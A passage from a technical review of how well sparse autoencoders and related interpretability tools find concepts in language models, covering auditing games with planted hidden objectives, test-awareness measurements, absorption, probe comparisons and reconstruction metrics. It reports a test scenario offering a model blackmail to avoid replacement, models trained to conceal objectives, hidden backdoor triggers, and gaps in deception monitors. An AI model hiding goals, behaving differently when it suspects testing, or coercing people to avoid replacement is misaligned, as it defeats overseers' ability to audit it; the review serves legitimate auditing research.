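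The solving times overstate how much SAEs helped. Teams 1 and 2 began as a single team. When one member solved the game in 90 minutes, before most of the others were awake, the organisers put that person in a separate team so that the rest could continue. The fastest time is therefore that of whichever member finished first. Team 3 also beat Team 2 without using SAEs. The clearest difference in the table is access to training data, which all three successful teams had.

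After the game, the researchers tried a simpler method, semantic search, in which a small embedding model ranks training documents by their similarity to a query. The synthetic documents made up only one in 10,000 of the pretraining documents that the teams received, but semantic search still found them with some of the prompts that had worked with SAEs. Marks and colleagues concluded that it could have reproduced the fastest team's solution. In such cases an SAE is mainly a convenient way to search text. They also found prompts that worked only with the SAE.

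### Descriptions without a dictionary

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method of discovery that has no fixed list of features. The method trains two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One describes an activation in prose, and the other is trained to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, so a natural language autoencoder (NLA) has the same goal as an SAE but uses a few hundred words instead of a few active features. The NLAs in the paper explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance.

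One of the first uses of NLAs was to investigate why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where the model switched to Russian, the NLA descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and before the most obvious cue in the prompt, the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions led them to suspect faulty training data, which they confirmed by finding examples that paired an English translation of a prompt with a response in the original language.

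The most important finding for safety was that Opus 4.6 often seemed to recognise tests without mentioning it. In one test, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined, and its written reasoning showed no suspicion, but the descriptions of its activations referred to the situation as a constructed scenario. To measure this more widely, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the description for any of them referred to being tested. By this measure, more than 5 percent of responses were aware in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its output.

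Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed when the belief probably would.

- In ordinary coding sessions, only 2 of 50 transcripts counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- In six evaluations, the researchers added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations, or subtracted it. The measure rose and fell accordingly.
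- In eleven evaluations, they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same each time, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

Together these checks are good evidence that the descriptions track something real about awareness of tests, but they do not show that the percentages are accurate. A response counts as aware because of one token in 50, and a different rule would give different figures.

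Individual descriptions are less trustworthy. When the researchers checked claims about the model's input text, they found false ones at a "substantial rate", which further training did not reduce. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that was not in the passage. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. Anyone can check such claims against the input, but there is no comparable check for claims about the model's internal state. The network that writes the descriptions may also add its own inferences.

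An NLA can mention a concept that no SAE feature represents, but its coverage is also incomplete. Each description is short, so it leaves things out, and 20 to 40 percent of the variance remains unexplained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that some information in a model, such as the trigger for a hidden backdoor, can't be put into words.

They compared the two methods on the model from the auditing game, this time with AI agents as the auditors. They trained both the SAE and the NLA on general text that excluded the synthetic documents. Agents with the NLA could identify the hidden objective even without access to training data. The SAE did not reliably help. It had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but apparently none for the idea of errors in reward models. In earlier work at Anthropic, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the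 synthetic documents and failed with one trained without them. The NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the altered model and so already contained what that model had learned. Even so, NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned particular quirks but never reward models.

### What a planted target can show

An auditor who did not know about the planted objective would have seen a feature for chocolate in recipes, perhaps counted it as a discovery, and had no reason to think that the SAE lacked a more important one. Most reports of discovery have this limitation, because researchers can count what they found but have no known set of concepts to compare it with.

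Occasionally the comparison comes by accident, as it did in the blackmail test. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, and it did so more often than the NLA detected. The random sample of 50 tokens had usually missed the relevant sentence, but even when the researchers looked at tokens right next to it, the descriptions did not mention a test. These failures would have gone unnoticed if the model had not written down its suspicion.

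Researchers can count what a tool misses if they plant the targets themselves. They need many targets, because a single one shows only whether the tool found it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models with implanted behaviours, such as hidden loyalties, that the models do not reveal when asked. If a tool found all 56, and the behaviours were a random sample of their kind, its true miss rate for that kind would probably be below about 5 percent, because a tool with a higher rate would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of finding them all.

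That figure may not apply to problems that arise on their own. In the auditing game, a small set of documents stated the model's secret outright, which Marks and colleagues warn may have made it unrealistically easy to find. A tendency that developed gradually from millions of ordinary examples might have no such documents behind it. But Marks and colleagues also trained the model to hide its objective, which may have made the game harder than a real audit. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

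The teams also knew that there was something to find and could recognise it when they found it. This affects when an audit stops. Two teams spent time on the model's belief that the year was 2025, which turned out to be a side effect of the synthetic documents, and moved on because it did not explain the behaviour. In a real audit, nobody can confirm which oddities matter or whether any remain to be found.

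For these reasons, a failure on a planted target is easier to interpret than a success. The SAE trained on general text did not help the agents find the objective, and that gap matters for auditing whatever else its dictionary contained. Finding a planted objective shows that a tool can find objectives planted in that way, but its miss rate for others remains to be measured.

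## Looking for concepts the model is known to have

Researchers can also look for concepts that a dictionary misses without planting anything in the model. They start with a list of concepts the model is known to have, either because it can answer questions about them or because a probe can detect them. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples to recognise one concept. Researchers then count how many of the listed concepts the dictionary has and how many it misses. People choose the list, so it is not a random sample of the model's own features.

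### The London boroughs

Templeton and colleagues ran a census of this kind on the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. They gave the model a short prompt naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which features were active on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each of the five most active features responds to, and a person judged whether any of the explanations gave the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing about the feature. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman did not count, but it would just qualify if it said the feature responded especially to Feynman.

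When asked, the model could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. In the dictionary of 34 million entries, the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of the 32 boroughs, so about 13 were missing.

The true share could be higher or lower. The census might have missed a borough's feature because it was the sixth most active or because Sonnet explained it badly. It could also have counted a feature because of an explanation that fits only the feature's strongest activity. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* argues, for example, that most of the text on which the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active has nothing to do with the bridge.

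A missing feature does not always mean missing information, because several features can specify a concept together. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a feature for large non-capital cities and a feature for places in New York state would together pick out New York City. Fifty features for states and 20 for kinds of place, 70 entries in all, could distinguish up to 1,000 combinations. The SAE's copy of an activation might therefore identify a borough that has no entry of its own. But someone who inspects the dictionary one entry at a time could miss a dangerous concept that two harmless-looking entries specify together.

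### How rare a concept can be

The concepts without a feature are mostly rare ones. Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 concepts each from chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They chose single-word names with few other meanings and counted how often each appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data, though the count is unreliable for a few words, such as "lead". Elements that appeared often almost always had a feature, while those that appeared rarely or never did not.

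Without their inactive entries, the three dictionaries had about 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million working features. In each dictionary, a concept became more than 50 percent likely to have its own feature at a frequency slightly below

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of working features}}$$

For the largest dictionary, this is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. The threshold was similar for all four kinds of concept. When the researchers multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of working features, the results for the three dictionaries fell roughly on a single S-shaped curve.

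Suppose a concept appears once in a billion tokens. By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion working features to be likely to have one for that concept, which is about 80 times as many as the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has. The concept would appear about 10,000 times in 10 trillion tokens of training data, which may be more than enough for a language model to learn it.

The computing power needed for training rises faster than the size of the dictionary. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each concept, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features, and the computing power depends on the product of the two. A dictionary 80 times larger would then take about 6,400 times as much computing power to train. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of all the features in Sonnet. They expected that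 finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computing power than training the model had.

The rule comes from one model and from concepts with one-word names, so it may not carry over exactly to behaviours. If it does, a dictionary's coverage of a hazard depends on how often the hazard appears in text, regardless of how much harm it could do. Deception is a common subject, and the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries have features for it. A model's reaction to a very rare trigger phrase could be far below the threshold. For hazards like that, the share $c$ in the earlier calculation about empty searches could be close to zero, even in a dictionary that covers common concepts well.

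It is unclear whether the relevant frequency is that in the SAE's training data or the model's, because the two datasets were very similar. The auditing game supports the first possibility, because agents using an SAE succeeded only when its training data included the synthetic documents. If the SAE's data is what matters, researchers can improve coverage of a hazard by adding text about it to that data, but only if they have already thought of the hazard.

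Templeton and colleagues also found that some features were active on both abstract discussions and concrete cases. One feature responded to descriptions of security flaws and to code that contained them. This gave them hope that general discussion of a danger in the training data might be enough for a dictionary to catch specific instances, though they called the evidence very preliminary.

### Feature absorption

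In the census, a concept counted as found if its feature was active on one prompt. That feature can still be inactive on other passages about the same concept, as the brain science feature was in Anthropic's later experiment. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named and measured one cause, absorption, in *A is for Absorption*. In absorption, a specific feature activates instead of a general one in some cases where both apply, as the greyhound feature did instead of the dog feature.

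They studied the first letters of words, because a word's first letter is never in doubt and the model can state it. One of their dictionaries came from Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. This dictionary had an entry that appeared to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. The entry was not active on "short", although the model knew the word's first letter and a probe could detect it. An entry for variants of "short" was active instead. Its direction overlapped with the probe's direction for S only about a fifth as much as the S entry's did, but it was about five times as active as the S entry is on words where that entry is active. It therefore added a similar amount of the S direction to the activation.

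The researchers then tested whether the model used this information. Removing the "short" entry affected the model's answer far more than removing any other. When they first removed the S direction from the entry, removing the rest had no significant effect. The model was therefore relying on information about the letter S that the SAE had stored in an entry for a single word.

This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty, just as a single entry for "red circle" does. Suppose $f_1$ ("starts with S") and $f_2$ ("short") are perpendicular directions of length 1. If the "short" entry points along $f_1 + f_2$, the SAE can leave the S entry inactive on "short" and still copy the activation perfectly, with a lower total strength under the L1 penalty.

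Chanin and colleagues prove this for any degree of absorption $\delta$ between 0 and 1, where $\delta$ is the amount of $f_1$ that the specific entry contains. The average total is

$$p_{\text{both}}\,(2 - \delta) + p_{\text{general}}$$

Here $p_{\text{both}}$ is the probability that both concepts are present and $p_{\text{general}}$ the probability that only the general one is. The total falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. In the toy experiment, the general concept was present in 25 percent of inputs and the specific one in 5 percent, so full absorption lowers the average from 0.30 to 0.25. In the proof, the combined direction can be longer than 1. Fixing its length at 1 makes the reduction smaller but does not remove it.

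The toy experiment also showed that having the right number of entries does not prevent absorption. The SAE had four entries for four features, and it recovered all of them perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature, the specific concept, occurred only together with another, the general concept, the SAE learned an entry for the general concept that was inactive whenever the specific one was present. In a variant where the specific concept sometimes occurred alone, the general entry stayed active when both were present, but its value fell from 1.00 to 0.67.

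To measure absorption in real models, the researchers looked for words where the probe detected the first letter but every SAE feature for that letter was inactive. They counted a word as a case of absorption if a different feature, partly aligned with the letter's direction, affected the model's answer much more than any other feature did. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe got right. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. This makes it harder to fix coverage by adding entries, because a dictionary has to grow to include rare concepts, but its features for common concepts can become less reliable as it grows.

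Chanin and colleagues thought their measure probably underestimated absorption, because it leaves out cases in which several features absorb a concept together. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, confirms that this happens often.

Absorption can occur even when the SAE reconstructs the activation perfectly. A monitor built on a deception feature could have the same kind of gap, missing any form of deception that was common enough in the training data to get its own feature.

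### Nested dictionaries

Changing the training loss greatly reduces absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the entries in a fixed order and made the SAE reconstruct each activation several times, each time using only the first $m$ entries. Leaving aside a minor term, the loss is the sum of the errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

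The main experiment, on the model Gemma 2 2B, used $m$ values of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The smallest of these nested dictionaries has room only for general features. If it contains "starts with S" but not "short", the S feature must be active on the word "short" for the copy to include the letter. The full dictionary can still have a feature for "short", but leaving the S feature inactive would now increase the error of the smaller dictionaries.

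The researchers compared this design with BatchTopK, a version of the TopK SAE that limits the average number of active features over a batch of tokens. Both SAEs had about 40 active features per token.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average number of features needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Of the two dictionaries, the one that explained more variance had almost ten times as much absorption. The nested version took about 50 percent longer to train.

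According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), the public Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, which cover Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, now use a Matryoshka loss. Absorption may therefore be less of a problem in the newest dictionaries than in those tested in 2024.

The method does not remove the problem entirely. The rate of 0.05 is for first letters and could differ for less tidy concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nested training does not guarantee the same useful features in another training run. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested several SAE designs on images and found that absorption still damaged the relationship between general and specific features. Besides complete absorption, they describe a soft form in which the general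 feature gets weaker as the specific one gets stronger. Language dictionaries may not have exactly the same flaws, but the partial absorption in the toy experiment is of this soft kind.

### Probes on 113 tasks

None of the SAEs in the first-letter study detected letters as well as a probe did. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had run on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

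The ordinary probes used the activation at the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, the researchers passed the same activation through an SAE, kept the $k$ features whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples, and fitted a classifier to those features alone. They set $k$ to 16 for probes that people could easily interpret and to 128 for better performance. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

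The main question was whether SAE probes would help someone who already had five standard methods. For each task, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data, then measured its AUC on separate test data. With plenty of balanced training data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than with the standard methods alone. An extra option can lower the test score if it sometimes does best on the validation data by luck.

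Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to be more useful when data was poor, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features is less able to fit noise. They tried training sets with as few as two examples, with classes as unequal as 5 and 95 percent, and with up to half the labels wrong. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. They also built eight tasks in which the test texts differed from the training texts, for example because they were in another language or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Ordinary probes generally did better on these too.

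A follow-up experiment suggests that the probe sometimes did worse because it relied on other features even when the dictionary had the right one. For three of the eight tasks, a language model ranked the probe's eight features by relevance, and the researchers dropped the least relevant ones. One task was to recognise the phrase "living room". The probe's features for this task included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects used in scientific experiments. Using only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC on the altered texts by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on a second. On the third, the researchers concluded that the probe needed all eight features.

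### Detecting harmful intent

After cleaning their data, Smith and colleagues tested a single concept, harmful intent, in more depth. Their detector had to recognise it even in kinds of prompt absent from its training data. They trained the detector on about 4,000 prompts. Some contained harmful requests disguised to get round a model's refusals, and others contained alarming text but asked for something harmless. A second test set of 3,850 prompts came from other sources and used other disguises. The activations came from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

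An ordinary probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes on a single SAE feature were much worse and failed to fit even the training set. Probes on about 20 features fitted the training set and worked well on new prompts of the same kind, but did noticeably worse on unfamiliar kinds. The team had expected the opposite from good SAEs.

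One possible cause was the SAEs' training data, which consisted of ordinary text formatted as user prompts and included no real chats. The team therefore trained the SAEs further on chat data, which closed about half of the gap between the SAE probes and the ordinary probe. Training new SAEs on chat data from scratch gave similar results.

The team also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, without limiting them to a few features. The table shows how much lower these probes scored than probes trained on the original activations.

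| Reconstruction from | Training prompts | New prompts, familiar kinds | Unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| SAE after chat training | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these differences are in AUC, like the team's other scores, the original SAE's reconstruction lowers the score on unfamiliar prompts from 0.999 to about 0.95. The probe would then rank a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 1 of every 20 pairs, instead of 1 in 1,000.

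Smith and colleagues considered several explanations for their results. The model might have no simple concept of harmful intent, or its concept might differ from the one behind the labels. The SAEs might lack some of the relevant features or represent them badly. The SAEs might represent accidental patterns in the training prompts just as well as the relevant concepts, so that training a sparse probe would not favour the concepts over the patterns. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true.

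These results were only part of the reason the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. Other groups had reported disappointing results from using SAEs to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. Most of the successes that were fairly compared with simpler methods seemed narrow or artificial. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, convincing uses for them should not be so hard to find. It planned instead to compare models with one another, and to study models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason at length before answering. It kept SAEs as a tool and called Matryoshka SAEs an encouraging development.

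### What a perfect dictionary would change

In his exchange with Marks, Nanda took the size of the gap between SAE probes and ordinary ones as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. He would have been satisfied if the SAE probes had done slightly worse, but a gap this large suggested to him that either harmful intent was not a real concept in the model or the SAEs were poor. He thought a complete and crisp decomposition should have done better.

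Marks replied that even a perfect decomposition might not produce sparse probes that generalise much better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, a question that is not specific to SAEs. He thought it would be fairer to let people decide which features a probe may use, based on their understanding of those features, as he and his colleagues had done to remove gender from the biography classifier.

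A small example supports his point. Suppose a dictionary perfectly represents two concepts, harmful requests and a certain style of disguise, and every harmful prompt in the training set uses that disguise. A sparse probe could rely on the disguise feature, fit the training set perfectly and then fail on harmful prompts without the disguise, even though the dictionary is complete. The living-room probe had a milder version of this problem.

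A reader commenting on the DeepMind post raised the related objection that the model's own concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from the labellers'. An ordinary probe can approximate the labellers' version by mixing many directions, while a perfect SAE would offer the model's version and so might score worse. The reader suggested testing whether features predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request.

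These objections weaken much of the probing evidence as a test of coverage. The averages over 113 tasks and the poor generalisation of probes on about 20 features are good reasons to prefer ordinary probes for detection, but a complete dictionary might have given similar results. The failure of single features shows that no one entry matched the labels for harmful intent, though several entries together could still specify it, as in the New York City example.

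The improvement from chat training is harder to explain without a gap in coverage. The model, labels and test prompts stayed the same, and only the dictionary changed. If the original dictionary had already represented everything relevant as clearly as possible, further training should have made little difference. The objections also do not undermine the first-letter results, which do not depend on how well a probe generalises. Chanin and colleagues traced a miss to a particular dictionary entry and showed that the model used that entry's information.

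Marks's reply does not apply to the probes trained on reconstructions, because those probes could use every direction in the reconstruction. If a decomposition missed nothing, its reconstructions would equal the original activations, and probes trained in the same way on either would get the same score. The drop on unfamiliar prompts is therefore evidence that the SAE lost or distorted something useful for recognising harmful intent.

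That result concerns one concept at one layer of one model, and it does not show what was lost. The dictionary might have lacked a direction, or the feature for that direction might have been inactive when it was needed. The loss was tiny on familiar kinds of prompt, so the copy kept nearly all the information a probe needed there. The model may also never use the missing information.

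## How much of the activation is reproduced

The DeepMind team's probes showed that an SAE's reconstruction of an activation can lose information about a chosen concept. Researchers can also measure the loss without choosing a concept, either by comparing the reconstruction with the original activation or by putting the reconstruction into the model and checking the model's predictions. These measures therefore come closest to testing everything at once, but they reduce the whole error to one average, which can look excellent even when a large part of the activation is missing.

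### The standard measures

Let $x$ be an activation, $\hat{x}$ the SAE's copy and $\bar{x}$ the average activation. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

and variance explained is $1 - \text{FVU}$. An SAE that always output the average activation would explain none of the variance, and a perfect copy would explain all of it.

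The other measures use the model's predictions. A language model gives each possible next token a probability $p$, and its prediction loss is the average of $-\ln p$ for the tokens that actually come next. Researchers replace the activation at one layer with the copy and let the later layers run as usual. If $L(v)$ is the prediction loss when the layer passes on the vector $v$, then

$$\text{splice cost} = L(\hat{x}) - L(x)$$

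A splice cost of 0.1 means that the probability of the correct token falls by about 10 percent on a typical token. Many papers convert this cost to a percentage called loss recovered, which compares it with the damage from replacing the activation with zeros:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L(\hat{x}) - L(x)}{L(0) - L(x)}$$

The percentage of loss recovered depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, and it rises to 2.2 when the SAE's copy replaces the activation and to 12 when zeros replace it. The SAE then recovers 98 percent of the loss. With a baseline that raised the loss only to 3, the same SAE would score 80 percent. Using zeros as the baseline inflates the score especially in the residual stream, because it deletes everything that earlier layers have computed.

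Gao and colleagues proposed estimating how much computing power it would take to train a language model to the same loss as the spliced one. In 2024, their GPT-4 dictionary of 16 million entries had a loss recovered of 98.2 percent, but the spliced model's loss matched that of a model trained with only 10 percent of GPT-4's computing power. Loss falls slowly as training continues, so even a small rise in loss can correspond to a large reduction in training. The second figure is easier to interpret, but calculating it requires knowing how loss falls with computing power for similar models, which outsiders often don't know. Two models with the same average loss can also fail on different things, so the spliced GPT-4 did not necessarily have the abilities of a smaller model.

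### Why variance is not behaviour

In the earlier three-number example, the activation was (3, 1, 0.5) and the copy was (3, 1, 0), which reproduced 98 percent of the squared length. If the next layer uses only the third number, the behaviour depends entirely on the 2 percent that the SAE left out, so substituting the copy destroys the behaviour. A different copy, (3, 0, 0.5), reproduces only 90 percent of the squared length but leaves the behaviour unchanged.

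Real dictionaries are usually less extreme. When Gao and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes with the same number of active features, splice cost followed reconstruction error along a smooth curve. This relationship did not hold in some comparisons, such as when they changed the number of active features after training. At the same reconstruction error, TopK SAEs had a lower splice cost than other designs. Reconstruction error is therefore a reasonable guide to splice cost when comparing similar dictionaries, but a poor one when comparing different kinds.

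Measuring how much the loss rises when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the original activation gets closer to the model's behaviour, but the result is an average over tokens. A dictionary could therefore miss a rare and dangerous behaviour entirely and still get an excellent score. If the replacement raised the loss by 5 on one token in 100,000 and had no effect elsewhere, the average increase would be 0.00005, far too small to notice.

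Even a perfect copy would not show that the SAE had found the model's features. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited entries could give every possible activation its own entry. It would copy each activation perfectly with only one active entry per token, the sparsest possible code, but would show nothing about how the model organises information. SAEs also often reconstruct the activations of randomly initialised models about as well as those of trained ones, according to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

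### One direction with most of the variance

The gap between variance and content can be far larger in real models than in the three-number example. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) examined ten open models in which a few activation coordinates take enormous values at a few token positions. These massive activations draw the attention of later layers to those tokens, and often depend very little on the text's content.

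Variance is based on squared distances, so these values dominate it. In the middle layers of the ten models, 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance lay along the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. Delisle and Tan call the variance in all other directions "content variance".

Let $w_1$ be the dominant direction's share of the variance. The total unexplained fraction is a weighted average:

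$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_1 + (1 - w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

Here $\text{FVU}_1$ is the unexplained fraction along the dominant direction and $\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$ is the unexplained fraction of everything else. The SAEs copied the dominant direction almost perfectly, and it contributed less than 0.3 percent of their total error. Dropping that term gives

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1 - w_1}$$

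In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ is about 0.9989, so the content error is roughly 890 times the reported error. The SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but only 67 percent of the content variance. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2 percent in the models Delisle and Tan measured.

| Model | Variance along dominant direction | Total variance unexplained | Content variance unexplained | Splice cost |
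|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.4% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.8% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.3% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

The Qwen SAEs leave more of the content unexplained than the Gemma SAEs, and splicing in their reconstructions degrades the model's predictions more. This is despite the Qwen SAEs explaining the most total variance of any in the table and the Gemma SAEs the least.

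All these SAEs were small, with only four dictionary entries per activation dimension, and were trained on 5 million tokens, so larger dictionaries could leave less content unexplained. They still did better than describing each activation with the 64 principal components that mattered most for it. On the same Qwen data and with the same number of coefficients, the principal components left 47 percent of the content unexplained, compared with 32 percent for the SAE.

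The distortion also depends on how researchers prepare the activations. Typical content error was about twice the total error in the public Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, but only 2 to 5 percent higher than the total in the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. OpenAI rescales each activation to a standard length before encoding it, which stops a few huge activations from dominating the average. The makers of Qwen Scope, a public collection, left out the most extreme activations during training. Qwen Scope's content error was about 99 times the total error when Delisle and Tan included those activations, but only 3 percent higher than the total when they removed them. A figure for variance explained therefore means little unless researchers also report how they prepared the activations or give a separate figure for the content.

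### Important features that do not recur

The dominant direction also distorts the search for important features. Researchers often test a feature's importance by removing it from the SAE's copy and measuring how much the prediction loss rises. In GPT-2, removing a single feature could raise the loss by about 0.16, roughly twice the increase from using the SAE's copy, which makes that feature look like one of the most important parts of the model.

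Delisle and Tan trained each SAE several times with different seeds, or random starting points, to see whether the important features recurred. They counted two features from different runs as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). On average, 47 of the 50 most important features in GPT-2 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Results were similar in four other models with a strongly dominant direction. In the two Gemma models, where the direction was less dominant, about 90 percent of the top 50 had a match.

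The features fail to recur because an SAE can build the dominant direction in many equally good ways. Suppose that part of the activation is (6, 0, 0). A single feature along the first axis can copy it with strength 6. Two features, (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), can also copy it if each has strength 5:

$$(3, 4, 0) + (3, -4, 0) = (6, 0, 0)$$

Another run might learn (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). Both pairs give a perfect copy, but any feature from one pair has a cosine similarity of only 0.36 with any feature from the other, so none match.

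The same example shows why these features look important. Removing the first feature of the first pair changes the copy to (3, −4, 0), which has a large value along the second axis that was not in the original activation. When Delisle and Tan removed only the parts of the top features that lay outside the dominant direction, they reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the damage in four models. The damage therefore came mostly from upsetting a balance between features and revealed little about any one feature's role.

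An L1 penalty, which penalises large feature values, nearly eliminates the problem. In the example, the pair has a total strength of 10 and the single feature only 6, so the L1 penalty favours the single feature, while TopK does not. Adding an L1 penalty to the GPT-2 SAEs raised the share of top features that recurred from 6 to 95 percent, and changed reconstruction error and the number of active features by less than 1 percent. The old L1 design has known faults, such as shrinking feature values, but it did better on this problem than most of its successors.

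### The correction, and what it leaves

Delisle and Tan's main correction removes the dominant direction from each activation, trains the SAE on the rest, and adds the direction back before passing the copy to the model. In the models where important features had recurred less often than average, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. The correction also freed SAE capacity for everything else. On tokens with massive activations, an uncorrected SAE had used about 63 of its 64 active features for directions partly aligned with the dominant one.

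| Model | Content unexplained, before | Content unexplained, after | Splice cost, before | Splice cost, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.0% | 21.8% | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| GPT-2 | 14.1% | 13.7% | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.5% | 24.3% | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 28.4% | 27.8% | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 21.5% | 0.080 | 0.078 |

The improvement was large for Qwen but small for the others. Across the nine models with this measurement, 11 to 28 percent of the content variance remained unexplained. The correction therefore fixes the ranking of features much better than it fixes coverage. It also did not make whole dictionaries reproducible, since only 44 to 68 percent of all features recurred after it.

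For an existing dictionary, researchers can leave out any feature noticeably aligned with the dominant direction when they rank features. This excludes fewer than 4 percent of the active features and makes the top 50 about as reproducible as retraining does. It also selects more useful features. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by editing five features from the top 50. This never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen with the original ranking, but with the corrected ranking it worked in 9, 32 and 4 percent of cases respectively. These rates are still low. Gemma-2-2B, which didn't have the ranking problem, reached about 65 percent with either ranking.

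### What the error consists of

If the unexplained part consisted only of features that the SAE had not yet learned, a large enough dictionary would eventually find them all. Gao and colleagues found signs that it would not. Their curves for reconstruction error fitted much better when they included a constant term, an amount of error that remains however large the dictionary grows. With $k$ active features per token, their formula for GPT-4 puts this floor at

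$$e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

of the variance, or about 20 percent for $k = 32$ and 18 percent for $k = 128$. This is an extrapolation well beyond any dictionary they trained. They suggested that the activations might contain unstructured noise or other structure that an SAE cannot copy with a few directions.

Engels and colleagues studied the reconstruction error of public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map to predict the error from the original activation and tested it on about 97,000 other activations. It predicted about half of the error on average, ranging from 15 to 72 percent between SAEs. A similar linear fit predicted the squared length of the error much better, often accounting for over 90 percent of its variation. Larger SAEs also tended to have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

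An error that a linear map can predict suggests that the dictionary is missing a direction, while an error that it can't predict may come from the way the SAE selects and scales the directions it has. In the three-number example, if the dictionary has no direction along the third axis, the error is always the third number, and a linear map can recover it exactly. If the dictionary has all three directions but a TopK rule drops the weakest, the error is whichever number is weakest for that input, and no linear map can reproduce that choice.

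Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three parts:

$$\varepsilon = \text{missing features} + \text{dense part} + \text{introduced error}$$

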